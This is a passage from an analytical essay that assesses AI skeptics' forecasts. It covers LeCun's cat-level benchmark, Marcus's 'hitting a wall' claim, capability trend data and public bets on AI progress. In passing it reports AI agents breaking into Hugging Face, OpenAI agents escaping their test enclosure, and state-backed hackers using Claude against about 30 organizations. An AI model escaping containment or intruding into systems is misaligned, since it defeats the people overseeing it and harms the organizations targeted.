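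LeCun wrote on the slide that the problem isn't fixable "without a major redesign", which left room for an exception. He told Manyika that systems which produce many candidate answers and use another network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". That describes some systems, but not R1, the reasoning model whose method the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. R1 still wrote one token after another, with no second network choosing among its answers. DeepSeek had changed the training, which is hard to call a major redesign.

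The same slides list "Reasoning, planning, math" and the use of tools such as search engines among the things language models are not good for. In 2026 LeCun told the BBC that language models were very good at programming and mathematics, but that these were well-defined, predictable problems. He was already teaching in 2024 that prediction works for text and other discrete symbols. Mathematics consists of discrete symbols, so by his own theory it belonged among the things language models are good for.

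LeCun's claims about the table, mathematics and tools are "met" as predictions about capability, but he hadn't tied any of them to danger. The results are a reason to discount his confidence about what language models will never do, and he remains confident. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026 that they were "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence. Three months earlier, in Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he had allowed that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way".

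### Whether danger needs a cat

The cat comparison is reassuring only if an AI that understands the physical world less well than a cat can't be very dangerous. LeCun comes close to saying this. At Sciences Po he argued that only an AI above human level could create the dangers that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described, and that no such AI would appear in the next three years.

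There is a good argument for the premise when the danger is extinction. An AI that killed everyone would need robots to run its power stations and chip factories and maintain its buildings. Today's robots can't do that, so it would run out of electricity. A system that can't cope with everyday physical obstacles also seems unlikely to defeat eight billion people who can. Ash, the skeptic in the 2023 forecasting study who wanted to see crazy advancement in robotics first, made roughly this argument.

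An AI can do terrible harm without outliving humanity, and it can pay, trick or persuade people into doing the physical part. In a 2024 study, conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months. The study used persuasion to correct falsehoods, but the same skill could also be used to spread them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without bodies, though LeCun blames the people who built the system meant to contain them. One Slashdot reader remarked that a coronavirus is much dumber than a cat. That isn't quite fair to LeCun, who was talking about machines that outwit people, but it does show that something can be dangerous without being clever.

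A reader commenting on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2024) agrees with LeCun about AI's current intelligence but expects AI to gain power partly by making people weaker, more alike and easier to manipulate. This route to power would not require a robot with a cat's agility.

The biggest problem with using cat-level intelligence as a warning sign comes from LeCun's own observations. He often cites Moravec's paradox, the finding that what is easy for people is hard for machines and vice versa. AI systems passed the bar exam before they could clear a table. If that pattern holds, cat-level skill in the physical world may be one of the last things AI achieves, and the warning would come after AI had overtaken people at programming, persuasion and scientific research. His 2023 post is still true in the sense that a system that can't do what a cat does isn't human-level in every respect,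 but dangerous abilities could arrive before cat-level ones.

He can reply that AI won't get far in research without a world model, and that the missing ideas will take years to find. He may be right, but this would be easier to check if he said what research, done by a system with no grasp of the physical world, would change his mind.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is trying to build a system that understands the physical world as a cat does. It raised $1.03 billion in its first round and, according to tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima*, plans to put its model to use next year, starting in industry. Alliancy's reporter drew the obvious conclusion that if understanding the physical world is what makes AI dangerous, LeCun's machines are the ones to worry about. LeCun says he would build them with "guardrail" objectives they can't change, so that they reject any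 plan whose predicted results break a rule. How well that protects people depends on how well the rules are written and how accurate the predictions are. But he proposed these guardrails years ago, so he wouldn't be inventing an excuse if he stayed calm about a machine with cat-level intelligence.

The condition has not been met. AI systems have some of a cat's abilities, but none of these results shows a machine matching a cat in all of them, even in a simulated room. LeCun "never promised concern" about risk, and he has kept the same requirement for more than four years. If AMI Labs or anyone else builds a system smarter than a house cat, he will no longer be able to tell people like Leike that it is too early to work on controlling the systems that follow.

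## The claim that deep learning was hitting a wall

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall." Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, is the method behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months after the essay appeared, and people have mocked the title ever since, but Marcus says events have proved him right.

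### What Marcus wrote

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus challenged the conclusions people had drawn from the "scaling laws" that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. Kaplan's team had found that language models predict text steadily better as developers increase the size of the network, the amount of training text and the computing power. Enthusiasts hoped that scaling up the same approach would lead to human-level AI. Marcus answered that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that the laws were only observed patterns, which might stop holding. "Indeed, we may already be running into scaling limits," he wrote, citing DeepMind research in which larger models gained less on some measures, including truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

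The title was bolder than that "may". He had already used the image in 2018, when he wrote in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and said he had anticipated this in 2012.

Marcus wanted developers to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, an approach called hybrid or neurosymbolic AI. A symbolic program follows explicit rules that work on any input, as a formula works for any value of x. He pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, in which a rule-based program beat the best neural networks by three to one. He also counted the Go program AlphaGo as a hybrid because it paired neural networks with a search through possible moves.

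Marcus attached no test to "genuine comprehension", so nobody can check that part. His remark about reasoning, common sense and truthfulness can be tested against results OpenAI published a year later. GPT-4 scored 95 percent on a common-sense benchmark where GPT-3.5 had scored 86. On school word problems it scored 92 percent, compared with 57 for GPT-3.5, though OpenAI had put some of that benchmark's practice questions into the training text. On a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, GPT-4 was at first only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and improved a lot after further training on people's ratings of its answers. So Marcus was wrong within a year about reasoning and common sense, and partly right about truthfulness.

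### What people mean by "the wall"

Arguments about the essay don't get resolved because people mean different things by "the wall." Some mean diminishing returns to scale, where training the same kind of network with ten times the computing power hardly improves the result. Others mean an end to progress by any method. Progress can continue after returns to scale shrink if developers find another way to improve their models. Still others mean that models remain unreliable, since a model can solve harder problems every year and still invent a court case when a lawyer asks for one.

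Marcus wrote mostly about reliability and returns to scale. The title on its own sounds like a forecast about progress in general, and his critics usually attack that forecast.

### Reports of a plateau

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a longtime advocate of scaling, told Reuters that gains from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that he had been writing about diminishing returns in 2022.

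OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model, but most reviewers found the improvement modest. It cost developers up to 30 times as much to use as the older GPT-4o, a price few customers would pay. It did make up answers less often, about 37 percent of the time on a factual quiz, compared with about 60 percent for GPT-4o.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Many users were disappointed, and some asked for the old model back. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". But GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling, because Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train it than to train GPT-4.5. It was also an imperfect test of progress, because OpenAI had released a strong reasoning model, o3, four months earlier, so users were comparing GPT-5 with o3 rather than GPT-4.

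### The measured trends

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models that were not all tested on the same ones. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model can complete with a 50% success rate.

| Date | Model | Epoch index | METR time horizon |
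|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 hours |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | – | at least 16 hours |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | – |

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the index grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, some 90 percent faster than before. A later Epoch estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year. The index was therefore rising steadily in late 2024 and August 2025, when people were announcing a plateau.

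METR's horizons grew faster still. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A correction in March cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, and later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at around four months. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its chart can't show whether the trend has continued or stalled since the spring of 2026. A long horizon also doesn't mean a model is reliable, because a model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length.

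On the other side, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat through mid-2026. If he is right, a model can score higher on benchmarks without getting much better at the work its own developers need done.

METR's investigators reached a different conclusion at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports their estimate that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. Their range was 1.3 to 3 times, and the estimate relies on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and did not otherwise speed up. Progress continued on both readings, and the dispute by then was over whether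 it had sped up.

### OpenAI's pretraining figures

Benchmarks can't separate returns to scale from everything else developers do. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that come closer. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured before any training beyond pretraining. The formula is

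log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

where N is the number of tokens in a text the model has not seen, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it was on average as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing the company's striking results in mathematics, and it was choosing among only about 2.1.

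Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the slower rate and takes less than one at the faster rate.

The slow stretch is Marcus's best evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little pretraining gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that most of the progress from 2023 to 2025 came from later stages of training. The plateau reports of late 2024 were therefore roughly right about pretraining at OpenAI, and wrong only if taken to mean that AI had stopped improving.

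The period of fast progress is the best evidence against him. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only in small part to AI doing the research. Machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka concluded in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining was not levelling off. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got the gains from two years of research at once. If so, the slow years reflect one company's engineering problems and are weak evidence about the limits of deep learning.

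OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which weakens the figures because such a test suits models trained on a lot of code. But Kaplan, whose 2020 paper Marcus had attacked, is now chief science officer at Anthropic, and in December he published a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

### Whether Marcus's defence holds

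In May 2026 Marcus posted that people misremember the essay, which he said was never about "AI's potential upper limits" (Marcus 2026). He had argued that purely scaling language models would not lead to AGI and that developers would need symbolic tools, which they have since added. Early in 2025 he had already noted in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that DeepSeek used rule-based checks to train its reasoning model. He made a similar claim about o3 and xAI's Grok 4 in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*.

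Marcus's favourite example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code leaked in March 2026. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes a 3,167-line component that matches patterns with old-fashioned explicit rules. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), one study estimated that 98.4 percent of the leaked code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

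The 2022 text supports a good deal of this. Marcus proposed hybrids in it and already called AlphaGo one, so he didn't stretch the definition later to defend himself. His later wording is firmer, though. *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* lists among the 2022 essay's claims that large language models would not get us to AGI. In 2022 he wrote that hybrid AI "seems the best way forward", although he also said that no single approach would ever be enough.

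The defence is weaker for reasoning models. A rule-based program marks their answers during training, but the resulting model is still a neural network with no hand-written rules, which most people would call deep learning. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would probably count that training as more scaling. Infobae quotes his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the amount of training. So part of the disagreement is about what "scaling" includes.

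Marcus has also put his claim in a form that is very hard to refute. On 26 May 2026 he wrote that neurosymbolic AI is "saving deep learning from hitting the wall" (Marcus (2026)). A halt in progress would then confirm that deep learning had hit the wall, while continued progress could be credited to symbolic methods. All software manipulates symbols, as he said in 2022, so any AI product can count as neurosymbolic.

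One way to test the claim is to compare hybrids with neural networks working alone. In 2024 DeepMind tested a hybrid on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It paired neural networks with formal proof software, took up to three days on some problems, and reached the silver-medal standard. The next year DeepMind reached gold with a language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary English within the contest's time limit. Marcus had cited an earlier DeepMind hybrid, AlphaGeometry, as evidence for his view, so the 2025 result ought to count against him.

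Another way to separate the model's contribution from the software's is to keep the software fixed and change the model. On the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months. Giving GPT-6 Astra a better harness then added 37 points. The surrounding software matters, as Marcus says, but better models accounted for more of the gain.

In March 2024, Marcus reviewed the essay line by line in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He marked nearly everything "still true", though he would have softened the title slightly. His assessment was generous, since he wrote that self-driving cars had seen no commercial rollout when Waymo had been selling driverless rides in San Francisco since August 2023. In 2025, he conceded that the essay had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool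 for writing reports from web searches, might work.

### The plateau as a reason for calm

Others used the plateau to argue that existential risk from AI was not urgent. The clearest case is Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary published a month before GPT-5. It argued that AI was not close to general intelligence because training had "hit a wall" in 2024, GPT-4.5 was only a modest improvement, and the gains from reasoning models were confined to science, maths, logic and coding. It also cited a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It concluded that there was "still plenty of time" to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and that policymakers should concentrate on more urgent harms.

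This was a weak inference even if the plateau was real, because nobody knew how long it would last. The slow stretch in OpenAI's pretraining ended about seven months later. The exceptions should also have worried the author, since AI research consists largely of maths and coding. The commentary says there was not "a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at a technician's level. By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting "meaningful design contributions coming from AI" to its newest models.

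This doesn't mean that superintelligence is near. The surveyed researchers may still be right that current methods won't get there, and some of the gaps the commentary lists in memory, planning and dealing with the physical world remain. But its author wrote that building generally intelligent systems before solving the alignment problem would be "extremely risky". Without the plateau, that warning still applies, and much of the reason for postponing safety work is gone. The commentary is a "not yet" statement, and its author said safety measures would become necessary as AI moved toward general intelligence. The verdict on the response is "no response found".

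Rohit Krishnan's argument for calm in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* depends less on a plateau. He thought GPT-5's lukewarm reception had woken up the "AI doomers", but he found the model amazing. He was calm because engineers fix a technology's faults as they build it, and faster progress doesn't refute that. He also cited the lack of ill effects so far, a point that is harder to make after the Hugging Face break-in. But not all the "doomers" had changed their minds. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were still worried in interviews from that period, which Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces.

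Marcus never drew the conclusion that Brookings published. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he rejects forecasts of AGI within two or three years but says society should work much harder on AI safety, because even 10 or 20 years is "not a lot".

### Marcus in late 2026

On 29 September, the day company leaders signed the voluntary agreement at the White House, Marcus argued on television that the industry could not be left to regulate itself (PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026)). In early November he told the Spanish broadcaster Gustavo Entrala that companies no longer rely only on making their models bigger, but let the public believe they do.

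A week later, Marcus (2026) argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that prices had fallen, competition had grown and profits remained elusive, while the Claude 5.5 models reportedly cost $10 billion to develop. He acknowledged that reliability might be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions that people are investing. He has warned about the finances since August 2023, so this forecast is separate from his claim that deep learning was hitting a wall and does not replace it. He has also backed some of his doubts about AI with wagers.

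The measures he said were faltering in 2022 get the verdict "partly met", because models have improved enormously at reasoning and common sense but still make things up. His claim that scaling alone won't produce AGI is "untestable" for now, since no leading company relies on scaling alone. His move from "deep learning" to "pure scaling" falls between two verdicts, because he gave the reason for it in the original essay but has not said what result would prove the narrower claim wrong. On risk, the verdict is "never promised concern", since the essay doesn't mention catastrophe. Stalled progress would not have reassured him much, because his fears are mainly about what companies do with the AI they already have.

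## Bets, scorecards and scored forecasts

Gary Marcus has offered several times to bet money on his doubts about AI. Other skeptics have also offered bets, or have published dated predictions and graded them in public. The two sides of a bet have to agree on a date and a judge, and the loser has to pay. Oren Etzioni set no date, judge or stake for his "canaries", the warning signs he listed, so there is no agreed way to settle whether they have been met.

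Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who bets more than almost any other academic, wrote a "Bettor's Oath" for people who make claims in public. The oath, as reprinted by Metaculus, commits them to "bet on my words, refine them, or recant" when challenged. But a bet covers only what its terms describe, and the loser can pay without reconsidering whether AI is dangerous.

### Caplan's exams

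In January 2023 ChatGPT got a D on Bryan Caplan's latest midterm in labour economics. Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. He bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that by 30 January 2029 no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms. Barnett chooses the AI and Caplan marks its answers. Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok if he thinks the marking is unfair.

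GPT-4 took the same midterm about three months later and scored 73 out of 100, where an A starts at 60. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan said he would not have been surprised by a C that year and a B in three years. He suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on his blog post, which included the answers, so he tried an exam from a new course. GPT-4 got the top mark in the class, 74 out of 90, and Caplan wrote in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, "This is the real deal."

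The exam also shows why Barnett needed a right of appeal. Caplan took five points off GPT-4's answer to a question about universal basic income, partly because it missed what he called the real point of experimenting with the policy, which is to convince supporters that it is misguided. A reader complained that Caplan was deducting points for disagreeing with his politics.

Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him, but he didn't concede, because he thought he had a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. He had won all 23 of his earlier bets, but he told The Guardian that he would probably lose this one (*This economist won every bet he made on the future*, 2023). Traders put his chances at 7 percent in early 2025, according to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The bet formally runs until 2029.

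### Caplan and the end of the world

In the same interview Caplan said he now expected AI to have bigger economic effects, and sooner, but he did not change his mind about extinction. He called the argument for it "bizarre", described it as the idea that an AI able to improve itself would instantly become infinitely intelligent, and objected that nothing else has ever been infinite. But the argument doesn't require infinite intelligence, only a machine that is better than people at getting what it was built to pursue.

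Caplan had already bet on the question in 2017. He paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if there are still humans on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could never collect if he won. In a comment on the post at Econlib (2017), Yudkowsky gave a joking reason for the bet. He had lost two large bets in 2016, one of them against Google's Go program AlphaGo, while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted to use this pattern. So the bet is poor evidence that Yudkowsky expected human extinction by 2030.

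In April 2026 Caplan made a second bet, paying Greg Colburn $250 in return for $500 in 2030. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, still scoffs at the idea that AI will cause human extinction, but says that anyone who fears it should think Caplan is more likely to lose now than in 2017, because AI has developed much faster than most people expected.

A commenter pointed out in 2017 that a bet like this is really a loan. Yudkowsky is paying about 5.5 percent a year in real interest and Colburn about 21 percent. A pessimist could often borrow more cheaply from a bank, and he wouldn't have to repay that loan either if the world ended. The bet is even weaker evidence of Caplan's beliefs. If he could otherwise earn 5 percent a year, he would come out ahead on average, provided Colburn pays, even if he put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 40 percent.

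Caplan also says he has never met a doomer who was borrowing massively to enjoy his final years. That would count against someone certain of doom by 2030, but most worried people put the chance well below certainty and spread it over decades. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying soon would be foolish to run up debts that he will probably have to repay. The blog Strange Loop Canon discusses why people who fear AI don't bet on it in the markets, and mentions the common reply that they did, by buying shares in the chip company Nvidia. But buying those shares was a bet that AI would be important, which an investor could make without fearing it.

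Caplan never said that an A in labour economics would make him fear extinction, so the verdict on him is "never promised concern". But he had the same reason for doubting that AI would earn an A and that it would cause extinction. He told The Guardian that he is "almost always betting against drama", because the past is the best guide to the future. A reader had warned him under the first post that someone who always predicts "no" will be right 95 percent of the time and miss every technology that transforms the world. After GPT-4's first A, Caplan agreed that AI was the exception to his rule. That weakens the rule as a reason to dismiss what AI might do next, so he should have become a little less confident that AI won't cause extinction, but he hasn't said so in print.

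### Two losers who conceded early

Barnett lost a bet of his own in the other direction. In 2022, he and Tamay Besiroglu, also of Epoch AI, wrote in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* that a claim of a better than 30 percent chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years was "strongly overstated". They offered to bet on a list of milestones, including scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, long before the 2026 deadline. One of them explained on Manifold that his timelines had been "simply too long", and that extrapolating past trends would have shown him they were likely to lose.

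Both men had bet against dangerous capabilities arriving soon. They changed their minds about how soon powerful AI would arrive, but neither became an alarmist. After AI reached the milestones, they set out to speed up its progress, and in 2025 they helped to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work throughout the economy.

### Marcus against Musk and Brundage

In May 2022 Elon Musk told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Others raised the stake, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) put the larger offer to Musk in Fortune, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*. Marcus bet that AI would manage no more than two of five tasks: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in a stranger's kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turn published mathematical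 proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus may have been lucky that Musk never accepted his bet. In January 2025, forecasters gave a 96 percent chance that AI would do at least three of the five tasks before 2030, according to the Metaculus page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

Marcus would have won another bet he offered Musk, this time against a bolder forecast. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that he offered to bet against this, and that an investor, Damion Hankejh, proposed raising the bet to $10 million. Musk didn't accept this bet either.

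Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds Brundage needs to be about 91 percent sure of winning to break even, and the Metaculus forecasters gave him 17 percent in January 2025. The panel has yet to rule on any task. On the public evidence in late 2026, they stand roughly like this:

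| Task | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without inventions | Close. Models can process long videos but still miss things that viewers notice |
| Answer questions about a new novel's plot and characters | Probably met |
| Write engaging short biographies without made-up facts | Close. Web search helps, but errors persist |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | Partly met. GPT-6 Astra did this in the small games of ARC-AGI-3, and large commercial games are harder |
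| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Partly met. Courts still catch lawyers filing invented cases |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Partly met. The length is now easy, and "bug-free" isn't |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not met |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed. The Riemann proof comes nearest, but Levent Alpöge steered it |
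| Convert any published proof into a form a computer can check | Close. Agents have converted some major theorems, but the task says "arbitrary proofs" |

Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, as well as everything else on the list. Marcus is the favourite. Much depends on how strictly the panel reads words such as "reliably" and "calibre", because a system that invents a legal case in one of every thousand briefs could pass or fail. Neither man is likely to learn much about danger from the result. Marcus's fears concern the companies, which could do harm with an AI that managed only six of the tasks.

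### The Turing-test bet

The oldest of these wagers dates from 2002, when Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each put up $10,000 for charity. Their test is much tougher than a casual chat. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing the computer and three people by text. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and be ranked at least as human as two of the three people.

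Nobody has yet run the contest that would settle the bet. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, found that people who chatted for five minutes with both GPT-4.5 and another person picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, when the researchers had told it to play a character. A suspicious expert with two hours would be harder to fool. In early 2025 Manifold's traders gave a 63 percent chance that an AI would pass the bet's version of the test by the end of 2029. Kapor had argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and emotions. Losing the bet would count against that theory, but he hadn't offered the theory as a reason to feel safe about AI.

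### Bets on the economy

The largest recent bet, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), is about economic growth. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that US output per person, adjusted for inflation, will at some point before the end of 2033 be at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. Output per person normally grows by about 2 percent a year. The odds imply a 20 percent chance of growth that fast.

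The bettors drafted the terms carefully. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still count only humans. The bet settles as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter, and a neutral arbiter will decide any dispute. But a disaster caused by AI would shrink the economy, so the people who bet against anything dramatic happening would win. The only reference to danger is in the payout, which requires Moll to send $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks if MacAskill wins.

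Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has a bet with Caplan that covers disaster as well as growth. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling output in 20 years would take growth of about 7.2 percent a year, more than twice the usual rate. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that he will judge the result himself and will count things that AI systems build in outer space. If Karnofsky wins because output has halved, Caplan will have some evidence of danger. Caplan has also bet Barnett that world output won't exceed its previous peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043, on terms set out in *Explosive Growth Bet*. All three bets are open.

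People worried about AI can end up on the losing side of bets on the economy too. Remmelt Ellen, who has helped to run the AI Safety Camp research programme, bet Marcus Abramovitch $5,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash as companies missing two of three revenue thresholds, one of which is $8.5 billion in quarterly data-centre sales for Nvidia. Fortune reported in August 2026 that those sales had reached $89 billion.

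### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel. He scores them every New Year's Day and plans to continue until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Marcus also publishes a list of predictions each year and grades the previous one. The table gives a stricter outsider's grades for some items from Brooks's 2018 list and Marcus's list for 2025.

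| Prediction | Grade |
|---|---|
| Brooks: no driverless taxis to arbitrary addresses, even in part of a major US city, before 2032 | Wrong by about eight years. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 |
| Brooks: a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning will emerge between 2023 and 2027 | Not yet. He counts generative AI, but that is deep learning |
| Brooks: no chatbot on the market with long-term memory and few repetitive habits before 2025 | About right. ChatGPT gained a memory in 2024 and still has habits |
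| Brooks: no laboratory robot that can get around nearly any American home before 2026 | Right |
| Marcus: no AGI in 2025 | Right |
| Marcus: AI agents will be far from reliable in 2025, except perhaps in very narrow uses | Half right. Programmers came to rely on them |
| Marcus: the big AI companies' valuations could start to fall in 2025 | Wrong. OpenAI's roughly tripled in the year to October |
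| Marcus: 2025 could see a large cyberattack in which generative AI plays an important part | Largely right. Anthropic reported that autumn that state-backed hackers had used Claude against about 30 organizations |

Brooks's record is good, and he deserves credit for publishing dated predictions and reviewing them every year. It would look worse if someone else had chosen the questions and marked the answers. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only when progress is fast. Brooks also chose subjects that promoters were overselling in 2018, such as flying cars and trips to Mars, and made no predictions about proofs, computer programs or pictures, where AI has surprised nearly everyone. He stresses that remote staff still help driverless taxis, which is true, but a passenger in San Francisco can get a ride between most addresses with nobody in the driver's seat.

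Marcus's wording makes some of his predictions harder to score as misses. In the one about valuations, he says only what "could" happen. Some of his predictions for 2029 cover only "pure" language models, which he says will still hallucinate and make stupid errors, while other architectures may do better. Traders gave these predictions 67 and 50 percent, according to Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*. If a 2029 chatbot makes no stupid errors, he can say it isn't pure, as he already has about reasoning models.

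People on the other side are also tempted to grade their own bets. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that within three years AI could draw scenes with the right objects in the right places. He declared victory after three months, but withdrew the claim after readers disputed his reading of the pictures. In 2025 he claimed the win again in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, available on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast.

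Brooks put nothing about danger on his scorecard. In 2014 he had written that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years, and no development in taxis or chatbots could count against that. In January 2026 he added a prediction closer to the question of danger, that developers would surround language models with mechanisms to keep them boxed in. Six months later OpenAI's agents got out of their test enclosure. Brooks expected most of the mechanisms still to be invented, so the escape doesn't refute him, but his calm about the next ten years depends on engineers inventing them in time. Marcus has scored a prediction about harm, the cyberattack, and it was one of his better ones.

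### The 2022 tournament, three years later

In the summer of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, in AI and other fields, about the chance of various disasters by 2100. The median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from AI at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert at 3 percent. The institute also asked about shorter-term events, partly to see whether accuracy on those could show whose extinction forecasts to trust. In 2025 it published a check of the forecasts that had come due.

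The forecasters had badly underestimated AI. Four questions asked about scores on three benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given about a 10 percent chance to what actually happened, and the experts about 25 percent. The median superforecaster had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. It came in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another researcher who worries about AI, had argued over the same event in 2021. Christiano gave it an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent. Yudkowsky, the more pessimistic of the two, was closer, though he also thought it unlikely.

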